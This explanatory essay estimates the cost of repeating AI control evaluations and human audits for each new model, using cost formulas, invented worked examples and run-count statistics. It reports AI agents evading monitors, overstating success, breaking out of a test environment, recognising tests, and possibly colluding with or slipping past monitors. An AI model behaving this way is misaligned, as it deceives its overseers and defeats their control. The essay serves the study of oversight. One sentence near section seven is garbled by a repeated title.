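# The cost of repeating control evaluations and human audits for each new AI model

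## What a control evaluation tests and what it depends on

AI control is the part of AI safety that deals with measures that should work even if the AI system is trying to subvert them. In addition to training a model to be trustworthy, developers who practise AI control restrict what the model can reach, watch what it does and keep the means to stop it. A control evaluation tests whether a given set of these safeguards would stop a given model from causing serious harm if it tried. Such a test requires computing, skilled people to play the attacker, and many hours of reading by humans, and new models keep arriving. If one project learns to control its AI systems cheaply, how much must another developer still spend before it can rely on the same safeguards?

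In October 2026 three US agencies recommended this kind of testing in voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable AI agents. Operators should use both people and AI systems to attack their own control measures before putting them to use, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that the agencies want a structured risk assessment before training runs, evaluations and deployments begin. A developer that follows the advice will pay for something close to a control evaluation more than once.

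Almost no one has published the cost of a control evaluation. The closest figures come from tests of AI agents, alignment audits, incident investigations, and assessments by outsiders who worked temporarily at an AI developer.

### The basic terms

In *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, the British government's AI Security Institute describes control as a conservative stance in which the developer assumes the model might be scheming (hiding its strategies while pursuing its own aims) and designs protections accordingly. Its examples of control measures include limits on access to sensitive resources, human approval for consequential actions, and the ability to end a deployment when something looks suspicious.

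Many safeguards also include a monitor, an automated system that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags what looks dangerous. Human reviewers then check individual outputs or actions, usually the ones the monitor has flagged.

In red-teaming, people or AI systems try to make safeguards fail so that the developer learns where they are weak. In a control evaluation, a red team competes against a blue team, which runs the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an evaluation in which a human red team takes over every model that the developer does not trust and tries to cause a safety violation.

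An outside organisation can do some of this work through an external assessment of a developer's models, records and safeguards. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders need such access because much of the risk depends on how a developer uses and oversees its models internally.

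The evidence from this testing goes into a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defines as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the particular conditions in which it will operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

### Control, capability and alignment tests

Suppose a company has given server access to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. The company's biggest fear is that the agent will copy the customer database to somewhere outside the company.

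A capability test measures what the agent can do. The testers put a dummy database on a practice server, remove the safeguards, tell the agent to copy the data out, and see whether it succeeds.

An alignment test measures what an agent tends to do. Testers give it ordinary work, or read records of its past work, and count how often it does things nobody wanted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research nonprofit Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Around 2% of sessions contained severe cases of evading a monitor, and around 2% contained severe cases of overstating success. These were cases such as merging code without authorisation, which is far less serious than stealing a database.

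In a control evaluation, the testers assume the worst about the agent's intentions and test the safeguards. The agent, or a red team acting in its place, tries to steal the database while the monitor is running and staff are on call. The testers record whether the data gets out before somebody stops it. The French AI safety centre CeSIA draws the same distinctions in its textbook.

A simple formula shows how the tests fit together. For deliberate harm on a given task,

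P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

An alignment test estimates P(attempt). In a control evaluation, the testers treat P(attempt) as 1 and estimate P(success | attempt) with the safeguards switched on. A capability test gives an upper bound on P(success | attempt), since an agent that cannot copy the database without safeguards will not manage it with a monitor in place. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls this an inability argument. In its control argument, restrictions stop an agent that could otherwise do the damage. A developer with a weak model may therefore need only capability tests, provided that the model was not holding back in them. Once the model is strong enough to do harm, the developer needs control evaluations, which take more work.

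Zhang's 2% shows why a developer might want both numbers. If every attempt succeeded, that rate would be intolerable for an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day. If the safeguards stopped nearly all attempts, the developer might accept it. P(attempt) is also the estimate that a scheming model has most reason to distort, by behaving well when it believes someone is watching.

### The model, the safeguards and the setting

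The result of a control evaluation holds for a particular model, behind particular safeguards, in a particular setting. The setting includes the agent's permissions, its tasks and the staff who respond to alarms. Suppose the red team in the company's evaluation made 200 attempts to get the database out, and the safeguards stopped every one.

Now the company replaces the model with its successor. The new agent does in four minutes what took the old one an hour, so the engineer no longer has time to read the alarm and cut the connection. Nothing else has changed, yet the 200 stopped attempts are now evidence about a retired agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case in which new failures escaped old tests. During limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had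 not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and only then restored limited access. Models can also change in ways that weaken a particular safeguard. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a reasoning monitor to check.

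A company can also keep the model and change the safeguards, for example by moving to a cheaper monitor or adjusting the filter that decides which alarms reach a person. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has acknowledged occasionally updating such filters without measuring the effect on how much harmful behaviour the system catches. The monitor is usually an AI model too, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that a safety case can fail if the monitoring model colludes with the agent. A new monitor therefore raises new questions, such as whether it would collude, even if it scores better on average.

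Safeguards can also change before evaluators finish writing their report. When two outside organisations reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, they assessed the system as it stood on and before July 21, but OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The company later said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

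The setting is easiest to overlook because it can change without anyone changing the AI system. For example, a manager might give the coding agent credentials for the payments server, another team might use it for a kind of work that the evaluation never included, or the night shift might lose two of its three engineers, leaving alarms unanswered until morning. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitoring did not detect an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was because the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved.

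The setting also includes the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. *Safety Cases* makes protecting them a premise of any control argument, because a thief could run the model without the control measures.

These changes don't necessarily make the agent more dangerous. The successor model may be worse at attacking, and the cheaper monitor may catch more. But until the company tests again or finds a good argument that the old result still applies, it has no grounds for believing that the agent is as safe as before. A second developer is in a harder position, because even if it copies the safeguards exactly, it may run a different model on different servers, with different people responding to the alarms.

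### The work in one evaluation

No agreed standard lays down how to carry out a control evaluation, but the work falls into a fairly natural order.

1. Describe the threat. The team decides which outcomes would count as serious harm and how the agent might bring them about. For the coding agent this could be the loss of customer data or a hidden change to the company's software. Without this step nobody can say later whether an attempt succeeded.

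2. Build realistic tasks. The team needs a copy of the working environment, with ordinary jobs to do and real opportunities to do harm, cut off from anything that matters. Parts of this are shareable, and the AI Security Institute maintains a growing suite of such environments called ControlArena. But a generic environment is only an approximation of any one company's servers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make results tell us much outside the specific settings of the test.

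3. Elicit the model's best attempt. A model that fails because it did not try has shown nothing about the safeguards. The danger has grown with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis that drew on more than 100 experts, say that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Testers respond by giving the model expert help or extra training. In *Safety Cases* the red team designs stand-in tasks that an agent would have to master before it could get around the safeguards, and the model must fail them even after training on human demonstrations.

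4. Run the tests. A run is one complete attempt by an AI agent at one test task. Results vary from run to run, so a team that wants a failure rate needs many. It also needs runs in which the agent works honestly, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every attack and make the agent useless.

5. Have people check the results. Automated scoring makes mistakes, and the model is a poor witness to its own conduct. In experiments by the AI Security Institute, models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when the testers asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The records may have holes too. When the evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they estimated that around 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, as Charnock and colleagues recount.

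6. Fix and retest. A test that turns up a weakness starts another round, because the repaired safeguards are new safeguards. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a developer decides on a release. The work can hold up everything else. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In that time it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments and widened its monitoring.

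7. Write the safety case. Somebody has to connect the threat, the test results and the actual conditions of use into one argument, and state what would make it lapse. This takes its own expertise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), or *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) 

draws on the established field of safety assurance to set out the limitations of the safety cases that alignment researchers have sketched so far.

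### Testing safeguards and running them

Testing whether safeguards work is a separate cost from running them. Once the coding agent is in daily use, the company pays for the monitor's computing and for the people who answer alarms, whether or not anyone tests the safeguards again. These operating costs can be large. Charnock and colleagues say that monitoring all traffic with the most capable monitors is very costly, so developers often use cheap monitors widely and keep the strong ones for riskier work. The trade publication eWeek, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, linked OpenAI's safety monitoring to 20% more computing overhead during development. That figure is for running safeguards and doesn't indicate what an evaluation costs.

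Charnock and colleagues report that the AI-assisted analysis in the Hugging Face investigation cost roughly $400,000 in model usage charges. The investigation examined an incident that had already happened, so the figure shows only what close reading of agent records can cost at scale.

Human review adds to the budgets for both daily operation and evaluation. In daily operation, people read flagged actions and approve sensitive ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that Singapore's governance framework for AI calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, including for irreversible actions and high-stakes decisions. In an evaluation, people judge whether the agent did harm in a given run and whether the monitor assessed the run correctly. The team is also testing the reviewers, because an alarm doesn't prevent harm if nobody responds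 in time. Developers may skip this part. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has said it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its own monitoring.

A developer can sometimes spend less on running safeguards by spending more on evaluating its model. The AI Security Institute argues that near-term models are unlikely to find the best possible attack, so developers can use what they know of a model's limits to design cheaper safeguards. The saving lasts only as long as those limits do, so the developer has to keep checking them. A project that reports cheap control may therefore mean only that its safeguards cost little to run. Another developer that adopted them would still need evidence that its own model has the same limits.

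## Which costs are paid once and which are paid again

A developer that wants to rely on another project's safeguards faces four kinds of cost.

- D is the cost of designing the methods, test tasks and tools. One project can pay it and let everybody use the product.
- I is the cost of integration, which means fitting that product to one developer's systems. Each developer has to pay this for itself.
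- E is the cost of evaluating one model, including the computing, the red-teaming and the checking of results. It comes back with every new model.
- A is the annual cost of human review while the safeguards are in use.

For the company with the coding agent, D is the cost of inventing the database-theft test and writing the code that scores it. I is the cost of having engineers rebuild the test on a copy of the company's servers. E is the cost of running the 200 attempts, and another 200 when the successor model arrives. A is the cost of the staff who answer the alarms.

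If the company releases m models a year and uses the safeguards for n years, its total cost is

D + I + n(mE + A).

Now suppose another project gives it the design work for nothing. The share of the total that it saves is

D / (D + I + n(mE + A)).

One-time costs stay fixed while the cumulative total grows every year, so their share of it shrinks towards zero. The share shrinks faster for a company that releases models more often.

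The formula makes sharing look better than it is. It leaves out the computing that a monitor uses in daily operation, which would add to the yearly costs. It also assumes that the company would otherwise have paid for the design work. A company that would have skipped the testing saves no money by getting the design free, although it may end up with a safer agent.

### A worked example

Nobody has published all four costs for a real developer, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose D is $20 million, I is $3 million, E is $1.5 million and A is $5 million, and the developer releases six models a year. Its yearly costs are 6 × $1.5 million + $5 million = $14 million. The second row of the table shows the effect of automation cutting the cost of each evaluation to a tenth.

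| Invented case | Total, one year | Share saved | Total, three years | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = $1.5 million | $37 million | 54% | $65 million | 31% |
| E = $0.15 million | $28.9 million | 69% | $40.7 million | 49% |

In the first case, getting the design for free saves more than half of the total cost only for about the first 15 months. By then, the $3 million for integration and the yearly costs of $14 million add up to $20 million, the same as the saving on the design. With twelve releases a year instead of six, the saving over one year would be 43%.

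Automation raises the share of total cost that free design would save, because it lowers the other costs while the saving stays at $20 million. But cheaper evaluation has a limited effect, because human review now makes up $5 million of the $5.9 million in yearly costs. Even if evaluating a model cost nothing, free design would save only 53% over three years.

These percentages depend entirely on the inputs. A developer with two releases a year and a small review team would save much more, and one that needs a lot of custom engineering would save less.

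### Shared tools

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A red-teaming method is non-rival, since ten developers can follow the same written procedure at the same time. But an evaluator can't spend the same hour attacking two companies' monitors, and a chip running one developer's tests isn't available for anyone else's. The giver therefore loses little by sharing D, while E and A use up evaluators' time and hardware that other developers also want.

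Organisations already share some evaluation work through two sets of free tools. Inspect is a framework for running AI evaluations, and Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests written for it. Before that collection existed, organisations kept their own versions of the same tests, which the AI Security Institute says led to duplicated work and a lack of peer review. Agent tests were also slow and complicated to set up. With Inspect Evals, a user can run them against any model with a single command.

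Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates alignment audits. One AI model plays the users and tools in a made-up scenario, the model under test responds, and a third model scores the transcript. Anthropic says that doing this by hand often involves building environments, running models, reading transcripts and adding up the results. With Petri, a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour with "only minutes of hands-on effort". Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research.

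Petri tests what a model tends to do, so it doesn't replace a control evaluation, but it shows how the costs divide. The scenarios and software belong to D and are free to new users. Running the scenarios belongs to E, because each new model needs its own transcripts. For the comparison in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), each model went through 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, which produced 362 transcripts. Three judge models then scored each transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores per model.

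Developers could share results as well as tests. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), who helped run Inspect Evals, say in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that organisations waste computing by independently reproducing the same results, and they propose a shared database of trusted results. Batzner, Nelaturu, Stachura and colleagues (2026) have since introduced Every Eval Ever, a common format and public database for evaluation results that covers more than 22,000 models. The database could save a second organisation from testing the same model again, but it can't supply results for a model that nobody has tested.

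Old results are also hard to reuse if their owners haven't kept the evidence. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to reconstruct a past claim from each of 124 units in a snapshot of Inspect Evals and succeeded for 14. Most of the rest had the code for running the test but lacked something else, such as the original model outputs or the judge's decisions. Running the test again would produce new evidence but wouldn't show whether the old claim was right.

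The scoring rule can also reverse which model looks more vulnerable. AgentDojo, one of the tests in the collection, measures how often attacks on an AI agent succeed. Under the published rule, 20.8% of attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Under another documented rule, which Qin and Tong class as disputed, the same outcomes gave rates of 32.0% for Gemini and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini. A developer that picks a monitor or model from somebody else's table needs to know which rule produced the scores.

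### Fitting a test to real systems

Shared tools reduce I less than they reduce D, because a realistic test has to look like the developer's own working environment. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked it which was which. Their "realism win rate" is how often the judge mistook the audit for real use, so a perfect imitation would score about 50%.

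The win rate was 4.6% when the auditor had to invent everything itself. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor a hand-assembled library of real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool definitions and codebases. The experiment covered five coding scenarios with ten audits each, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of work. The extra realism did not significantly change how often the tested model cheated.

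Developers might be able to share some of this library. When Kissane and colleagues used codebases less closely related to the scenario, realism fell only slightly. A public collection of real prompts and code could therefore save each developer some of the work, at least for coding agents.

High-stakes scenarios were much harder to disguise. In one, the tested model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Using real prompts and tools alone left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to only 19.3%. This is a problem for control evaluations, which use many scenarios like that. Even if a developer's test server looks exactly like the real one, an agent may still find an unguarded customer database suspicious.

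Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over Petri's development from Anthropic, describes a later add-on in *Petri Dish* that makes some of the fitting easier. It runs audits inside the scaffold, the software that surrounds a model in real use, with the scaffold's real prompts and tools. For a common scaffold such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a user can start an audit from the command line. A company with its own scaffold, permissions and alarm procedures still has to connect them, and has to redo some of this work whenever they change.

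### Tests that wear out

The formula treats D as a one-time cost. This is reasonable for a written method, but less so for test tasks and monitors.

A task set may need revising once models learn to recognise it. Petri came out in October 2025, and by January 2026 Anthropic had inspected and revised Petri's existing scenarios by hand because many capable models could tell that they were in a test. Staff added concrete names and places, removed language that hinted at a lack of oversight, and made opportunities for misbehaviour subtler. They also built a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and triggers a rewrite if the move looks unrealistic. On Claude models, the two changes together cut signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, a big improvement that still leaves about half of the problem.

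The repairs also changed what the test measured. Some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, and the researchers concluded from the transcripts that this was probably because the opportunities were now so well hidden that the models missed them. A lower score on the new version could therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it didn't notice the opportunity. Someone has to work out which, and may need to run older models on the new version before comparing them with newer ones.

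A published task set can also end up in the internet text that developers use to train models. The next model may then have learned the answers, or learned that a particular server with a particular customer database is a trap. Abbas and colleagues call this leakage a persistent challenge. Keeping the tasks private helps, but there is no standard way to give outsiders access without risking a leak, and the Inspect Evals maintainers have had difficulty getting results on private sets. A task set therefore isn't fully non-rival, because the more widely its designers share it, the sooner they may have to write a new one.

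Monitors also have to be adjusted for new models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company's monitor gives every action a suspicion score and sends the top-scoring ones to a person. With the old model, 1,000 actions a day crossed the threshold, the most the staff could read. The new model writes longer and stranger commands, and now 3,000 cross it. If the company raises the threshold to get back to 1,000, the monitor may start missing attacks, and the only way to find out is to run attacks again. Setting the threshold is therefore part of E, even though the monitor's software may be a shared, one-off product.

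Anthropic had a related difficulty with its realism classifier, which had to remove accidental signs of a test while keeping the odd situations the test was meant to contain. The classifier sometimes intervened too much or too little. It monitors an auditor rather than a potentially dangerous agent, so it doesn't provide a figure for how often a control monitor needs recalibration.

### Checking the tests

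Automated tests also need people to check them. On Inspect Evals, contributors run new tests on strong models and compare the scores with the originals. They should investigate any difference of more than 5 percent. Abbas and colleagues say such differences are fairly common because researchers often don't publish their exact settings. People also read the logs to make sure a broken tool isn't making the model look weak. When the code changes, they have to repeat the manual tests.

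AI can do some of this auditing cheaply. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that reads a test task, its reference answer and its scoring code, and reports faults. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), such as instructions that left out essential information or scoring scripts that rejected correct answers.

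The researchers sampled ten audits from each of six benchmarks. The average cost was about $0.60 per task, with a range from $0.40 to $0.80, at May 2026 prices for Claude Opus 4.7. A full audit of a 500-task benchmark would therefore cost $200 to $400. This is far less than most control evaluations cost to run, and a developer could repeat the audit after every update.

However, that price covers only a list of suspected faults with suggested fixes. Somebody still has to decide whether each fault is real and repair the task. When people checked 56 of the major faults the tool reported, they judged 73% correct under a strict standard. A version that could also read records of past runs found only 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of one coding benchmark had fixed independently. The $0.60 figure is for the simpler version, which doesn't read those records.

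Safety tests seem to need the most attention. Wang and colleagues report major faults in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, the highest share of any field they examined. Half of the faults in that field concerned the scoring. The cost sample of six benchmarks included no safety benchmarks.

In a hypothetical 500-task safety set with the same fault rate, the tool would flag about 211 tasks. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each and cost $100 an hour (both invented figures), checking them would take about 53 hours and cost about $5,300. That is at least 13 times the cost of the automated audit, and it doesn't include repairing the tasks. A control evaluation could be harder to check, because its tasks often involve several systems and an attacker who is trying to confuse the scorer.

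### Paying for upkeep

Maintaining a public test collection takes a permanent staff. In a 2025 funding appeal, Arcadia Impact, which managed Inspect Evals, budgeted £90,000 for September to November if it received the money it requested. This would pay for the equivalent of about three full-time staff. At that rate, a year would cost £360,000, or roughly £4,000 for each of the 90 or so evaluations in the collection. An organisation asking for money has a reason to stress its needs, but the sum is small by the standards of AI development.

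The appeal also describes the effects of inadequate upkeep. Users who didn't trust the tests ran their own quality checks, so several organisations paid for the same work. Changes in outside software broke some tests. Others still ran but behaved differently, and people might not notice until the results looked strange.

By 2026 the Inspect Evals collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations, and its maintainers decided that maintaining them all in one package was "not sustainable". *About the Register* explains that since May 8, 2026, creators have kept and maintained new tests themselves, while the central site only lists them. This keeps an update to one test from breaking another. But most quality checks no longer prevent a test from being listed, so users have to judge whether it is good enough.

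The formula can include this with one more term. Let U be the yearly cost of keeping the shared design usable, so that the total becomes

D + I + n(U + mE + A).

In the worked example, suppose U is $4 million, another invented figure. The three-year total is now $77 million. A company that receives the original design free but must maintain it alone saves 26%. If the project that designed it also supplies the updates, the company saves 42%.

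Over time, a single gift of methods and tests saves a company a shrinking share of its total costs, eventually almost nothing. If updates are also free, the saving never falls below 22%, because the company avoids $4 million of its $18 million in yearly costs as long as the updates continue. Ten developers that each did this maintenance separately would spend $40 million a year on work that one team could do for $4 million.

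## The computing cost of testing a model

Free methods and free updates still leave each developer to pay E, the cost of evaluating its own models. Computing is the easiest part of E to price, because AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. If a test has N tasks and the agent attempts each of them k times, the computing bill is

N × k × (a + w + j),

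where a is the cost of running the agent once, w is the cost of the monitor that watches it, and j is the cost of the judge model that scores the result.

### What sets the bill

Doubling the length of a run can roughly quadruple its cost, because an agent normally rereads everything that has happened so far at every step. Suppose the coding agent takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 of which the agent wrote itself. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 2.55 million, but writes only 25,000. Over 100 steps it would read 10.1 million, about four times as many. Many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which reduces this effect.

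Prices per token vary even more. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash costs $0.10 and $0.40. Without discounts, the 50-step run would cost about $40 on Opus and 27 cents on Flash. The company can't save money by testing the cheaper model, because the result has to hold for the model it plans to use.

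The cost of a test also depends on the scaffold around the model. A project called Exgentic spent $22,000 running different agent setups on identical tasks and found a 33-fold spread in cost. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better agent. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one setup cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. The red team in a control evaluation needs the model's best attempt. It can't assume that the most expensive setup is the most dangerous, so it may have to pay to try several before the real test begins.

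Grading an AI agent's work can cost more than running the agent. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and scores the work on 8,316 criteria. Running an agent built on OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for the whole test. Grading with the smaller model o3-mini added $66 per paper. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, about twice as much as running the agent.

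Using fewer model calls to judge a transcript can make the scores less accurate. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, labelled 65 transcripts of Petri audits by hand and compared several judges with those labels. A judge that scored one quality per call matched the labels better than Petri's standard judge, which scores every quality in a single call. They scored two of their measures in separate calls and a third with the standard judge, then averaged the scores of two judge models, so each transcript needed at least six calls.

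A monitor's cost depends on how often it rereads the agent's record. At Opus 4.1's prices, reading the coding agent's finished 100,000-token record once would cost $1.50. Rereading the whole record after every step would cost almost as much as running the agent.

### Measured costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public project that runs AI agents on standard tests and tracks the expense. Hugging Face reports that HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or about $1.84 per run, using nine models and nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. An independent reproduction cost $46,000. These are capability tests, so the figures roughly indicate the cost of running the agent. A control evaluation adds the cost of running the monitor.

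Costs vary widely around the average. One run of GAIA, a test of general-purpose AI assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and its setup.

HAL's $40,000 paid for only one attempt at each task. Running each task eight times would raise the bill to about $320,000, and running PaperBench eight times would cost more than $75,000 for a single agent. Repeats are useful because an agent's results vary between attempts. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it must succeed at a task in all eight attempts.

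That drop is smaller than chance alone would produce. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, eight successes in a row would happen only 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸ = 0.017). A score of 25% suggests that the agent handles some tasks almost every time and often fails at others. Safeguards might likewise stop one kind of theft every time and another only half the time, and repeating tests of the first kind would not reveal the weakness against the second.

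Testing a model before it is finished can also add to the cost. The Pythia project published 2,464 checkpoints, or saved versions of its models from different points in training, and researchers noted that evaluating checkpoints could cost more than the main stage of training. Few developers would run a control evaluation on every checkpoint of a large model, but a developer that uses unfinished models internally has good reason to test some of them.

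### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

In 2022 a project called HELM put 30 language models through 42 sets of tests, at a total cost of roughly $100,000. Other researchers later found they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group cut MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because a small share of the questions often accounts for most of the differences between models.

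The largest savings Hugging Face found for agent tests were a factor of 2 to 3.5. They came from keeping only tasks of medium difficulty, meaning those that agents had solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. Agent tests often have only a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, but each task is a long run with an unpredictable result, so even a shortened test is expensive.

Even that saving may not be possible in a control evaluation. These methods preserve the ranking of models, but a company testing its safeguards wants to know how often a rare disaster would happen. Suppose one attack on the customer database has worked once in 500 attempts. A filter that keeps only tasks of medium difficulty would remove that attack from the test, even though its one success may be the red team's most important finding.

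The company could save money by running a small test first. HELM's shortened version gives every model a cheap test and keeps the detailed testing for the best performers. Similarly, the company could try 100 attacks on its new safeguards and pay for the full evaluation only if all 100 fail. This saves money only when the safeguards are bad, since good ones still need the full evaluation.

### How many runs are enough

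Suppose the safeguards fail in a fraction p of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs n clean runs, where n is large enough that safeguards with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have less than a 5% chance of producing them all. Solving 0.999ⁿ < 0.05 gives n = 2,995, or about 3,000 runs. For other small failure rates, the number of runs is close to 3 divided by the rate.

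By this rule, the company's 200 stopped attempts show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. Even a bound of 1 in 1,000 isn't very strict, because at that rate an agent that attacked once a day would have a 31% chance of succeeding at least once within a year. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs.

At HAL's average of $1.84 per run, 3,000 runs would cost about $5,500, but harder tasks cost much more. The figures in the table are Hugging Face's prices for one pass through each test, divided by the number of tasks and multiplied by 3,000. For the first three tests, the price is that of the most expensive pass on HAL. The other two have a single estimate each.

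| Test | Tasks | Cost of one pass | Cost per task | Cost of 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | $77 | $0.75 | $2,300 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | $1,610 | $5.37 | $16,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (coding) | 50 | $1,600 | $32 | $96,000 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 75 | $5,500 | $73 | $220,000 |
| PaperBench (reproducing papers) | 20 | $9,500 | $475 | $1.4 million |

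The coding test is closest to the company's situation. Testing six releases a year at $96,000 per model would cost $576,000. That total doesn't include the monitor or the runs with an honest agent that the company needs to measure false alarms.

The figure of 3,000 runs also assumes that nothing gets through. A test with one failure would need about 4,700 runs to support the same claim. The company would probably rather fix the flaw, but the earlier runs didn't test the repaired safeguards, so it would have to pay for another 3,000 clean runs.

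The runs also have to be independent, which is hard with a small set of tasks. Suppose the company writes 300 tasks and runs each one ten times. In the worst case, the outcome depends entirely on the task, so the safeguards always stop the theft in some tasks and never in others. Then 3,000 clean runs give the same 1% bound as 300. To get the stronger bound, the company would have to write more tasks, which takes skilled people as well as computing.

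### What a clean record can miss

A bound from testing holds only for situations like the ones in the test. Suppose 1% of the agent's real jobs give it access to the payments server, the test included no such jobs, and the safeguards don't work there at all. If the agent attacks equally often in all its jobs, at least 1% of attacks will succeed. That is ten times the bound, and more runs of the old tasks won't reveal the problem. A scheming agent could succeed even more often by waiting for one of those jobs before attacking. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so developers have to work out how well their measurements carry over to unfamiliar ones.

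The calculation also assumes that the model attacks as hard in the test as it would in real use. If it holds back in half the runs, only 1,500 count, and the bound doubles to 1 in 500.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI studied models that did a lot of "metagaming", or thinking about what a test checks for, and found that they respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This somewhat surprised the researchers, since a model might be expected to behave better when it knows someone is testing it. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but they don't help a company that needs to know whether the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

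Developers can use more computing to make a test harder to recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues did this for Petri audits with a method called critique refinement. For every move, the auditor drafts four versions. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft, the auditor rewrites it, and the copy picks whichever version looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four winners go into a knockout competition. Counting one call for each step, the auditor's side of the conversation takes 31 calls per move instead of one.

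The researchers tried this on 149 scenarios. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the realism win rate rose from 10% to 26%, well short of the 50% that a perfect imitation would score. It rose from 14% to 23% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only from 2% to 7% on Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% on GPT-5.5. Running coding audits inside a real scaffold also helped Sonnet much more than the others. Its win rate rose from 9% to 21%, while Opus 4.8's rose from 2% to 3%. Using both methods together worked better than either alone.

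Making audits more realistic took more computing, and the more the auditor refined its moves, the further it tended to drift from the scenario the researchers had asked for, especially with GPT-5.5. A developer would have to discard or repeat audits that no longer tested the intended behaviour.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested whether longer audits would have been a better use of the money. They gave the ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it go back and try different approaches, which cost about as much as critique refinement. The long audits found more worrying behaviour but were less realistic. Even the most realistic attempts reached a win rate of only 18% on Sonnet 4.6, against 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. The researchers think longer audits are better at provoking misbehaviour from current models, which rarely seem to game the tests. Realism matters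 more if a developer suspects its model does game them.

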